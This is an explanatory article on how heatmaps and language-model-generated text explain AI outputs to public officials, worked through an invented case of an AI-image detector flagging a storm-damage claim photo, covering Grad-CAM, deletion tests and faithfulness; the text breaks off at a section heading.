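# Explaining AI outputs to public officials with generated text and heatmaps

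## The official, the system and the explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why an AI system gave a particular output. Its explanations sometimes pair a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the result, with a short text in which a language model puts the result into ordinary words. Researchers first developed explanations of this kind to help developers debug and validate their models. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) point out in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* that managers, auditors and other decision-makers now also use them to oversee and justify automated recommendations. Some of these decision-makers are public officials.

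In an invented case, a municipality pays households for storm damage to their homes, and a claims officer decides who gets money. One claimant sends a photograph of a torn roof. An AI system for detecting AI-generated images gives the photograph a score of 0.92, labelled "probably AI-generated". The officer sees the photograph next to a copy with a red patch over the roof edge. The text underneath reads: "The texture along the roof edge looks unnatural, which suggests an AI-generated image." The officer must decide whether to pay the claim, refuse it or investigate it.

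Real claims offices have dealt with similar cases. After the New South Wales floods of early 2022, people trying to defraud the state's recovery grants submitted computer-generated images of flooded offices, according to the Batemans Bay Post's *Fake photos, receipts in NSW grant fraud*. The agency Service NSW blocked about 3,600 claims, worth $38.6 million, on suspicion of fraud of all kinds. Image models have become much better since. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, shows photographs of minor car and water damage next to AI-altered versions in which the damage looks far worse.

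In the storm case, the system estimates where the picture came from, while the officer has to find out whether the storm damaged the roof, and how badly. A claimant may have used an image model to exaggerate a real but modest hole in the roof. The flag would then be correct, but the household would still have a loss. "Investigate" can therefore mean several things, and Debevoise lists photographs from more angles, the original image file, a live video call and a site visit. It also warns insurers against denying legitimate claims in their zeal to catch fakes.

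### Who the officials are and what they know

An official here is a public employee without machine-learning training who sees an AI output while deciding a case. Examples include the claims officer, a benefits caseworker with a flagged application, a border guard with a face-match score, and a licensing clerk whose software has marked a certificate as suspect. Police employees in the Netherlands already work with a system that classifies text. In interviews for *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*, they cared more about whether an explanation was useful and usable than about whether it made the model interpretable.

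Most officials know a little about AI but very little about how to read an explanation of its outputs. Poland Insight's *Artificial Intelligence Training Urgently Needed in Poland’s Public Administration, Experts Say* reports that in a survey of more than 8,000 Polish officials by the country's digital ministry, around 84% rated their own knowledge of AI as basic or intermediate and 3% as advanced. These self-ratings may be too high or too low. Training is usually limited. OECD's *Building an AI‑ready public workforce* describes foundational courses for general employees as often short and online, and gives the example of a French health insurance fund's one-hour, self-paced module on generative AI. EU law requires organisations that deploy AI to ensure a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff, but according to the OECD, most public institutions have no structured way to identify the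 AI skills their staff need.

A developer can do much more with the same red patch than the officer, who has one photograph and cannot alter it or the system. The developer can run the system on thousands of photographs, edit an image to see how the score changes, and look through the training data. If the heatmaps keep highlighting a watermark, the developer has found a shortcut, which is a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not what the system is supposed to detect. The developer can then retrain the system.

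Clinicians are a closer comparison, and researchers have studied them far more, but their training in reading the images limits how far the findings apply to officials. For *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students to read chest X-rays with AI advice. They chose people who had learned to read such images so that participants would not have to depend wholly on the system. When a heatmap marks part of a lung, these readers can look at that part and judge for themselves whether it shows pneumonia. The claims officer may know a lot about roofs, storms and the street in question, but has no comparable training in spotting generated pixels, and a good fake may show no visible signs. The other large group of research subjects is lay people, mostly without professional knowledge of the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis,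 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate use of AI advice, of which 20 had novices as participants and only two had domain or AI users.

### Score, attribution, heatmap and text

The *score* is the number the system gives a case. Here it runs from 0 to 1, and a higher number means a stronger match with what the system learned to treat as AI-generated. A score of 0.92 is not necessarily a 92% probability, so more or fewer than 92 of every 100 photographs with this score may be fakes.

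An *attribution* is a calculation that assigns each part of the input a share of influence on the score. For a photograph, the parts are pixels or small regions, and a *heatmap* (also called a saliency map in research papers) shows their shares as colours over the image. In the storm case, red marks strong influence. Kayser and colleagues made their heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a widely used method based on a network's internal feature maps and their gradients.

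*SHAP*, a widely used attribution method for tables of data, gives each feature a signed contribution, positive if it raised the score and negative if it lowered it. Suppose the municipality also ran a fraud model on two columns of the claim form, the amount claimed and the number of earlier claims. With neither column known, the model's output is 0.20. Knowing only the amount raises it to 0.50, knowing only the number of earlier claims raises it to 0.30, and knowing both raises it to 0.80. The amount therefore adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, and SHAP takes the average, 0.40. The same arithmetic gives earlier claims 0.20. The starting value and the two contributions add up to the output (0.20 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.80).

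With more features the method averages over every possible order. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give a general formula for the contribution of feature *i*, which is equivalent to this average:

$$\text{contribution of } i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v(B_\pi \text{ and } i) - v(B_\pi)\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, which can come in $n!$ different orders, and $\pi$ is one of those orders. $B_\pi$ is the group of features that come before *i* in that order, and $v$ is the output when the model has only the features in the brackets after it. The difference is the change in output when *i* joins the features before it, and the formula averages that change over all the orders. Lukassen and colleagues remark that understanding outputs like these requires statistical knowledge that decision-makers typically lack. An officer could easily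 misread the 0.40 as a 40% chance of fraud.

That difficulty is the usual reason for adding *generated text*, an explanation in ordinary language written by a language model. In Truss and colleagues' experiment, a language model received the finished graphic and background on the system, then wrote an explanation under fixed headings. One graphic showed a circuit board with a bright patch over a connector. Its explanation included the sensible caution that the colour shows where the system found an anomaly, but not why it occurred or what kind of defect it is.

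The text in the storm case lacks that caution. Its mention of the roof edge could come from the heatmap, but "looks unnatural" could not, because no colour on the map represents texture or unnaturalness. The language model added that phrase, perhaps from the photograph itself, or perhaps because explanations of fake images usually contain similar wording.

Heatmaps and generated text are both local explanations, which explain a single output, while global explanations describe how a system behaves in general. Both are also post hoc, meaning that separate steps produce them for a system that is already trained. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn that post-hoc explanations may not follow the true rationale of a prediction.

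### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes what drove the system's output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers repeatedly confused the two and that this was dangerous. Their example was a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model made the prediction. They thought the worst case might be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

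Suppose the storm system reacted to compression marks that a messaging app leaves all over a picture. The red roof edge and the remark about texture would then be plausible but unfaithful. The officer would zoom in on the roof, perhaps find it a little odd, and become more certain without good reason. Now suppose the system had instead picked up a real trace of image generation in a patch of empty sky, and the heatmap marked the sky. That explanation would be faithful but look implausible, and the officer might well dismiss a correct flag. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a similar finding from image-classification research, where implausible explanations led participants to underestimate the system's accuracy.

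Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning by inspecting it, since anyone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. One can test a heatmap by erasing the parts of the input it marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg add that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable because any explanation simplifies, so it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. In their view, text from a generator that learned to imitate human explanations comes with no guarantee of faithfulness.

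Kayser and colleagues treat an explanation's factual correctness about the image as a separate property. The explanation may be correct that the roof edge has a smeared texture, even though the system never used that texture.

### Understanding, trust and reliance

*Perceived understanding* is how well people say they understand a system. Truss and colleagues measured it by asking people to rate their agreement with the sentence "I understand how the model works" on a five-point scale. *Tested understanding* is the understanding people demonstrate, most often by predicting what the system will do, which researchers call forward simulation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats forward simulation as a minimal requirement and uses a task in which neither domain knowledge nor visual intuition can help participants guess.

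*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a model after seeing its explanations, but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. The municipal officer may likewise feel sure after fifty claims that the system "goes for strange edges". A supervisor could test this by giving the officer twenty new photographs without scores and asking which ones the system will flag. The set should include ordinary-looking photographs that the system flags and odd-looking ones that it passes, because otherwise the officer could do well using common sense alone.

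*Trust* is an attitude and *reliance* is behaviour. Truss and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the model's prediction, whereas a study of reliance records whether people act on the advice. An officer who trusts the system may still send an inspector because the rules require it, and one who distrusts it may still follow its advice to refuse a claim because two hundred more are waiting. Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that trust measures do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Following earlier work, they define appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

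*Overreliance* is accepting advice that is wrong, the definition that *Show me the evidence* (2026) also uses in a study of fact-checking. *Underreliance* is rejecting advice that is right. For the flagged photograph the possibilities are these:

| | The photograph is AI-generated | The photograph is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer treats it as fake** | appropriate reliance | overreliance |
| **Officer treats it as genuine** | underreliance | appropriate rejection of the advice |

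Overreliance here can leave a family with a damaged roof and no money, and perhaps an accusation of fraud. Underreliance can lead the officer to pay public money for damage that never happened. Investigating postpones the decision, but it takes an inspector's time and makes the claimant wait. The officer cannot tell from the screen whether the system is right. Researchers can count these errors only because they know the right answers in advance.

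*Calibrated trust* is high where the system is usually right and low where it is usually wrong. Suppose the storm system does well on wholly synthetic pictures but badly on genuine photographs that a phone has sharpened automatically. A calibrated officer would take the flag seriously for the first group and be wary of it for the second. Trusting the system more on every picture would make matters worse for the owners of the sharpened photographs. Calibration also requires knowing how often the system has been right on similar pictures, which a local explanation normally doesn't show.

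### The three aims

Mumuni and Mumuni list transparency, trust, fairness, safety, accountability and easier debugging among the benefits of explanations. For someone in the claims officer's position, the intended benefits are understanding the output, trusting it to the right degree and being less likely to misuse it. Misuse here means using the output for something it cannot support, such as pasting the heatmap into a refusal letter as proof of fraud.

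An official can understand a system without trusting it to the right degree, and can trust it to the right degree and still misuse it. For example, an officer might learn to predict perfectly which photographs the system will flag, but have no basis for deciding how far to trust it because they don't know how many of the flagged photographs are fakes.

Users can also make better decisions without understanding the system. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text-processing system whose heatmap highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust outputs with sensible-looking heatmaps, and their results would improve, but every heatmap would misrepresent what the system did. In an experiment that measured only users' accuracy, this explanation would appear successful.

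A rise in trust does not show that trust has become better calibrated. *Perceived System Predictability* reviews research that includes a comparison in which perceived explainability was strongly associated with trust but only modestly with task accuracy. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, found a similar split among retired Dutch police officers, whose stated trust rose with a combination of text and visuals but whose decisions did not improve.

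Much misuse depends on people other than the official. Raees and Papangelis note that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. If the municipality's procedure is to refuse every claim with a score above 0.90, an officer who knows how far to trust the score sends the same letter as a colleague who always believes it. A rule that nobody may refuse a claim on a flag alone would prevent that, even in an office where no one can read a heatmap.

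## Computing a heatmap and testing whether it reflects the system

A short calculation produces the red patch over the claimant's roof edge. Anyone who can run the system can test whether the score depended on that part of the photograph, but the heatmap doesn't show whether anyone has done so.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) developed the method for convolutional neural networks, which process an image in a series of layers. Each convolutional layer produces *feature maps*, each a small grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each place in the image. Deeper layers respond to more complex patterns, but the final layers of many networks lose information about position. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore use the last convolutional layer as a compromise between detecting complex patterns and preserving position.

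The next step is to find out which patterns raised the score. For every number in a feature map, the computer calculates a *gradient*, the rate at which the score would change if that number rose slightly. The average of these gradients is the feature map's weight. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results and replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

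Here $A^k$ is feature map number $k$, $Z$ is the number of cells in that map, $y$ is the system's score before conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight. ReLU turns negative values into zeros, and $L$ is the heatmap.

Suppose the storm system had only two feature maps, each with two by two cells:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

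If the gradients for the four cells of $A^1$ are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, its weight is 0.5. Say the same calculation gives $A^2$ a weight of −0.4, so that more of its pattern would lower the score. The weighted sum then goes through two more steps:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-0.8\\0.5&-1.2\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.25&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first arrow is ReLU. The second is a rescaling that display software usually adds. It subtracts the smallest number from every cell and divides by the range, so the results run from 0 to 1. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and colours it. If the top left cell covers the roof edge, the officer sees a red roof edge, a faint tint below it and nothing on the right.

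But the bottom right cell, at −1.2, lowered the score by more than the bottom left cell raised it, and the heatmap shows that cell in the same colour as one with no influence. Selvaraju and colleagues had a good reason for dropping negatives. Their networks chose among many kinds of object, so a negative region in a map for "cat" probably belonged to something else, such as a dog, and maps that kept the negatives were worse at locating the cat. A detector of AI-generated images has only two answers, so a negative region is evidence that the photograph is genuine. ReLU therefore deletes any evidence the system found in the claimant's favour.

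Rescaling removes information about the absolute strength of the evidence. If every number in the example were divided by 100, the final grid would still be [[1, 0], [0.25, 0]]. Unless the map is completely blank, some spot will be fully red, whether the photograph scored 0.92 or 0.15.

The heatmap also lacks fine detail. The last feature maps of a network often have 7 by 7 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. If the system first shrank a photograph 4,000 pixels wide to that size, each block is about 570 of the original pixels wide. Smooth enlargement hides the blocks, but the heatmap is still too coarse to show an officer the exact flaw, even if they zoom in on the red patch.

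### Covering parts of the image instead

The officer presumably wants to know whether the photograph would still score 0.92 without the roof edge. A gradient does not show this, because it measures the effect of a very small change. *Occlusion* is more direct. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square over an image and watched the classifier's output to see whether the classifier had located the object or was relying on its surroundings.

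Occlusion takes 49 extra runs of the system with a 32-pixel square and a 224-pixel image, if the positions don't overlap. If covering the roof edge lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.60, that block gets 0.32. If covering the garden raises the score to 0.95, the garden gets −0.03, which a designer could show in blue. Occlusion therefore keeps the evidence against the verdict, and each number can be explained to an official as how far the score moved when that block was covered.

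The main disadvantage of occlusion is the amount of computation it needs. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps looked very similar to occlusion maps but took orders of magnitude less computation. Occlusion can also miss evidence that occurs twice. If the roof edge and the chimney both contain a telltale trace, and either is enough for a high score, covering just one barely changes the score, so both appear irrelevant. The results also depend on the size of the square and what fills it.

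### What "Grad-CAM" means on newer systems

Many current image systems are *vision transformers*. They cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and repeatedly mix information between the tokens. They lack the feature maps that Grad-CAM requires, so whoever applies the method has to choose a substitute, such as the tokens at some point in a layer or the attention values that control the mixing.

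In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited how researchers make this choice. They searched major computer vision and machine learning venues and one open-access journal, and found 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. In 101 of the papers, researchers cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, in 17 they cited only a code library, and in 13 they cited no earlier Grad-CAM work. In only 26 did they justify their adaptation or explicitly rely on earlier work that had adapted the method, and those 26 papers included 13 different adaptations.

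They also computed the alternatives for one standard vision transformer and one photograph of a dog. The choices yield well over 100 maps that somebody could reasonably call Grad-CAM. Some of the maps they show concentrate on the dog, others mark its surroundings or look almost inverted, and some from the final layer are nearly blank. An author could pick the most convincing one, deliberately or not. So if the supplier writes that the heatmap "uses Grad-CAM", the municipality still doesn't know which calculation produced the red patch. It would have to ask which layer was used, which numbers stand in for feature maps, and how the software combines them.

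### The deletion test and control maps

Looking at heatmaps is a poor way to check them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with two experiments. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned. In the other, they trained networks on data with shuffled labels. A heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal in both cases. Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed. Guided Backprop, a gradient method that discards negative values, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM for finer detail, failed. Their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained network.

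*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the images and the task, and that Guided Backprop also passed in a modified version. Passing shows only that a map depends somehow on the trained network, so the map could still mark the wrong places.

The *deletion test* is more demanding. The tester erases the highlighted region and measures how much the score changes. To interpret the result, the tester also needs a *control map* made without using the system.

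Suppose the storm photograph's score falls from 0.92 to 0.90 when the tester removes the red region, and from 0.92 to 0.89 when the tester instead removes a random region of the same size. This result doesn't support the map, because removing the random region lowered the score slightly more. If removing the red region had lowered the score to 0.40, and removing the random one had still lowered it only to 0.89, the tester would have good reason to think that the roof edge mattered.

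One picture can give a misleading result, so testers repeat the comparison on many. They also usually remove parts of each picture in steps, starting with the region marked most important, and average the drops in score. Suppose removing the top 15%, 30% and 45% of a picture lowers the score by 0.12, 0.32 and 0.52, an average of 0.32. If the drops for the random map average 0.15, the heatmap's advantage on that picture is 0.17. Across all the pictures, testers want the average advantage to stay above zero even after subtracting the margin of error.

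Random noise is an easy baseline to beat, so good tests add others. One is a blob in the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put the subject. Another is an edge map, which can look persuasive because it follows the outlines of objects.

### Deleted regions look strange to the system

A photograph with a grey rectangle over the roof is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the system handles such pictures badly rather than because the roof edge contained the evidence.

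Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network from scratch on images altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the useful information, so the original network failed mainly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

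To solve this, Hooker and colleagues deleted the highlighted pixels from all training and test images, trained new networks and measured how much accuracy fell. Several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new networks are not the one whose heatmaps they are evaluating. This is a serious drawback for the claims office, because the officer needs to know whether the municipality's system used the red regions, and the test would show only whether those regions contain useful information about fakes.

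Other researchers have tried to make the deletion less conspicuous. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) fills in the deleted pixels with a noisy interpolation. Attribution methods then ranked in nearly the same order with and without retraining. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. That would make retraining unnecessary, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both this procedure and the retraining procedure have a bias that depends on how blurry a heatmap is.

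In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) used an image generator to repaint the highlighted region so that it showed the system's second most likely answer. They then checked whether the system switched to that answer. The repainted pictures still looked natural, and the test distinguished real heatmaps from random ones, which tests that deleted the region, blurred it or filled it with average colours often failed to do.

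Comparing with a control map removes part of the problem, because the random region gets the same grey filling, but it doesn't remove all of it. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the SmoothGrad method did so well on conventional tests because its maps scatter over the whole image, and deleting scattered areas causes more disturbance than deleting a compact patch. The filling can also change which method does best. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, Grad-CAM and an attention-based method were consistently the strongest on the deletion test, but their order depended on the filling.

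*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that deletion tests measure only the system's output, so they cannot establish that the system handled the altered picture using the same internal process as the original. This is true even when the deleted part is replaced with something natural-looking.

Repainting does not help with detectors of AI-generated images because, as Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues point out in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), the image generator would add the trace the detector is supposed to find.

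### A detector for fake review photographs

Kuturin and colleagues' study is the closest available match to the storm case. It used photographs that customers attach to reviews on online marketplaces. Moderators there rely partly on these photographs when approving refunds, and may have to justify a rejection on appeal. The dataset contained 169,751 real review photographs and 16,776 pictures from ten image generators, for a total of 186,527 images. No product appeared in both the training and test sets, so a detector could not succeed by memorizing products.

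Their best detector nevertheless got most of its near-perfect score by telling one file format from another. The real photographs had come from a service that stored them as WebP files, while the generated images were JPEGs. The detector's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.09 on this test set. When the researchers re-encoded the generated test images as WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 on the same re-encoded images, which suggests that re-encoding had not simply destroyed the evidence that the images were generated, though these detectors were weak on this collection to begin with.

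The obvious repair, re-encoding only the generated images, made the problem worse and harder to notice. The retrained detector scored 0.9976 on images prepared the same way, but it gave generated files in their original format a median score of 0.0004 and caught only 24.7% of them. In a small hand check, it labelled every file that had passed through the team's own converter as fake, including real photographs. Giving real and generated images the same final encoding worked much better. The detector the team finally selected reached 0.892 on files in their original formats.

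Some sensitivity remained even then. The researchers took 3,000 files, half of them generated, and gave each one eight different encoding histories. For 33.0% of the files, the detector's verdict changed under at least one of them. This matters to a claims office because claimants send photographs by email, upload form and messaging app, and each route may compress the file differently. A heatmap does not reveal the problem. When a shortcut drives the decision, a faithful heatmap marks the places where the shortcut had its effect, so the officer sees a red roof edge whether or not the detector relied on a shortcut.

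Kuturin and colleagues compared seventeen heatmaps, including two controls (the centre blob and the edge map), with a random map on the selected detector. They used 200 real photographs with a local AI edit and 60 wholly generated images, and filled deleted regions with blur. They counted a map as successful only if the whole 95% interval for its advantage over the random map lay above zero. Twelve of the seventeen succeeded on the edited images and eight on the generated ones.

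The only methods that failed on the edited images were the two control maps and all three variants of Grad-CAM. No Grad-CAM variant did better than the random map on the generated images either, and one did worse. The table gives the average advantage over the random map, with its interval, for these five methods and the three strongest. Of the methods not yet introduced, RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages them, weighting each one by the resulting score. Attention rollout tracks how information mixes between patches through the layers.

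| Map | Edited images | Generated images | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | +0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) | 15.0 |
| Occlusion | +0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | +0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) | 44.9 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | +0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) | 2.2 |
| LayerCAM | +0.025 (−0.007 to 0.074) | +0.015 (−0.005 to 0.036) | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to a transformer | +0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) | 0.1 |
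| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (−0.027 to 0.036) | −0.016 (−0.038 to 0.007) | 0.2 |
| Edge map (control) | +0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) | 0.3 |
| Centre blob (control) | +0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) | 0.04 |

This result is a problem for anyone who planned to show officials Grad-CAM heatmaps, a popular choice that takes little compute. It does not show that Grad-CAM fails everywhere. The detector is a vision transformer, so the result covers only some of the many adaptations that Wall and colleagues describe. Grad-CAM also did well on the breast scans, probably because it is better suited to a lesion, which sits in one place, than to traces of image generation.

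The ranking also depends on the detector. With the badly repaired detector, which labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no map beat the random one on edited photographs. The detector's output hardly changed from one edited photograph to the next, so a map had little to explain. A supplier's test results for one version of a system are therefore weak evidence about the next version.

The test has weaknesses, most of which the researchers point out. They used only blur as the filling with the selected detector, and their version of occlusion also works by blurring, so the test may have favoured it. On the older detector, switching from blur to average colour reversed the sign of the advantage for a whole family of methods. Both results were too uncertain to mean much, but the reversal is a reason to test with a second filling. Sixty generated images is also a small sample.

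They consider beating the random map necessary but not sufficient for a map to count as an explanation, and they call their own preferred map "a localiser, not an explanation". They also ran no study with moderators, so their results cannot show whether any of these maps helps a person decide. Separate experiments have examined how people read heatmaps.

### Evidence spread over the whole picture

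The detector did react to deletions in wholly generated images, but deleting the centre changed its output less than deleting a random region. Kuturin and colleagues argue that this is because the evidence for image generation is a statistical property spread over the whole frame. Image generators leave slight regularities in texture and in the fine grain of the pixels, which can appear in the sky as much as in the roof.

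A heatmap can make nearly equal contributions look very different. If the storm photograph is divided into 49 blocks and each contributes between 0.018 and 0.020 to the score of 0.92, every block matters about equally. Rescaling turns 0.020 into 1 and 0.018 into 0, so the officer sees a red patch in one place and no colour in another. Deleting the red block lowers the score to 0.90, and so does deleting almost any other block. If all the contributions were exactly equal, the rescaling formula would divide zero by zero.

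A designer could avoid the false contrast by fixing the colour scale in advance, so that 0.020 is always pale. The whole picture would then have an even tint, which would be more accurate, but an official might reasonably conclude that the system had found nothing.

Some systems also use measurements that are not tied to a location in the image. Besides the transformer's output, Kuturin and colleagues' detector used 44 hand-designed statistics, 32 of which described how much coarse and fine variation the central part of the image contained. Such a statistic summarises a whole area, so there is no natural way to divide it among pixels.

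An uncoloured area can also be misleading because the transformer in this detector received only a square from the middle of each photograph. In 98 of the 368 edited pictures that the team used to check the position of their maps, part of the edited region lay outside that square. If the storm claimant had added a fallen tree at the far left of a wide photograph, the heatmap might leave the tree uncoloured because the transformer never received that part of the picture.

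### Comparing heatmaps with the regions people mark

A very different way to evaluate heatmaps is to ask people where they would look. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, showed 52 AI-generated pictures to 100 participants aged between 18 and 50. The participants marked one or two points in each picture that they thought had traces of AI generation, and wrote down why. The researchers combined the points for each picture into a map of human attention and compared it with heatmaps from 16 attribution methods, applied to four detectors. In their view, the best method for a detector is the one whose heatmap most resembles the human map.

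Poletti and colleagues acknowledge that this measures plausibility. They assume that the methods' original publications have already established faithfulness. That assumption is hard to defend because the same methods passed or failed the deletion tests depending on the detector. A method that is faithful to a network that recognises dogs may not be faithful to one that detects generated images.

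The participants often marked different things from those the heatmaps highlighted. When they marked a person in a picture, 62.3% of the marked items were faces or hands. Agreement with the heatmaps was highest in pictures without people. It was lower for pictures from DALL-E 2, an older generator with more visible mistakes. The researchers conclude that the flaws people notice most in these pictures differ substantially from those the detectors pick up.

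The researchers also sorted the marks by the reasons people gave, and compared heatmaps with the human maps using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two maps with the same pattern and 0 for two that do not overlap. For marks that people explained by visual quality, such as odd textures or lighting, the highest average similarity any heatmap reached with the human map was 0.47. For marks explained by unrealistic content it was 0.46, and for single reasons it ranged from 0.18 for a strange background to 0.43 for a famous person behaving or appearing oddly. A completely uniform heatmap has a similarity of about 0.45 with a human map that evenly marks one fifth of the picture, so values like 0.47 are weak evidence of agreement unless one knows how a control map would have scored.

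Kuturin and colleagues also had a more objective test than people's guesses. They knew which region an editing tool had been told to change in each of their 368 edited photographs, so on a sample of 200 they checked whether the strongest point of each map fell inside that region. It did for 65.0% of the edge maps and 60.5% of the occlusion maps, even though the edge map doesn't use the detector at all. On another measure of overlap, one of the team's own methods scored below the random map, although it had passed the deletion test on both kinds of image. How well a map located the edited region was therefore not a reliable guide to whether it showed what moved the detector's score.

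A heatmap that is faithful to the system may also make sense to people more often in ordinary object recognition. In a user study by Cohen and colleagues, people's preferences among heatmaps agreed much better with the researchers' repainting test than with conventional tests. If a network recognises a dog by its head, a faithful heatmap marks the head, and people find that sensible. With AI-generated images, people look for bad hands and impossible shadows, while the detector may be using pixel statistics that nobody can see.

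Choosing a heatmap by its resemblance to human marks is therefore risky in the storm case. People asked to find the flaw in the photograph would probably point to the torn roof edge. A supplier who picked the method that best matched their answers would get a red roof edge whether or not the edge affected the 0.92, and a language model describing the heatmap would then have a convincing location to write about.

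## Generating text from a heatmap and checking its claims

At best, a heatmap shows where the system found its evidence. A text about the heatmap usually also covers what the system found there and why that points to a fake, as the remark about unnatural texture does in the storm case. How much of this is guesswork depends on the information used to generate the text.

| Way of producing the text | Input | What the input supports | What it does not contain |
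|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Score and coordinates | The score and a position | Names of objects, reasons |
| Language model given attribution numbers | Features, their values and contributions | Which features counted, in which direction and order | Why a feature counted |
| Multimodal model shown the heatmap | Photograph with coloured overlay | A named location, visible properties of the photograph | Whether the system used those properties |
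| Chain of heatmap, caption and rewriting | A caption, usually with the photograph | Whatever the caption kept | Anything the earlier steps lost |
| Words from the network's own channels | Weights and activations, plus a word list | The listed words closest to the patterns that counted | Patterns without a word on the list |
| Model explaining its own answer | The case and the answer | Facts about the case | The process that led to the answer |

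### Templates, numbers and pictures

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "The score is __, and the heatmap is strongest in the __ of the picture." Ordinary software fills in "0.92" and "upper left". The resulting text is dull, but it is wrong only if a measurement is wrong or the designer wrote something false into the template. The software has coordinates but no names for objects, so it can't fill a gap with "roof edge".

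A language model that receives attribution numbers can write more freely. For the municipality's fraud model, it might receive attributions of +0.40 for the amount claimed and +0.20 for the number of earlier claims, and correctly write that the amount raised the output most. If it adds that fraudsters tend to exaggerate their losses, that claim comes from its training text. This approach suits tables because every number belongs to a named feature. For a photograph divided into 49 blocks, the model would receive a number for each block's position but no description of what the block shows.

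A multimodal model, a language model that also accepts images, can process the photograph with the red patch on it. Truss and colleagues used this approach for their circuit boards. The model can recognise a roof edge and may identify tiles that look smeared. But it processes the photograph separately from the detector, so a correct remark about the tiles is no evidence that the detector used them.

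Models can also have trouble naming the right place. In *GAVEL*, Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) gave models images with captions, most of which contained an error. The models had to explain the error and draw a box around the part of the image that revealed it. GPT-5's explanations scored 70 out of 100, with GPT-5 itself as the grader. Only 34.1% of its boxes met the loosest standard, which required the overlap with the human annotator's box to be at least 30% of the area the two boxes covered together. These images had no heatmaps, and a bright red patch is presumably easier to find. Newer models may also do better. Still, a good explanation is weak evidence that the model has located the right spot.

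### Chains of models: DF-P2E and LayLens

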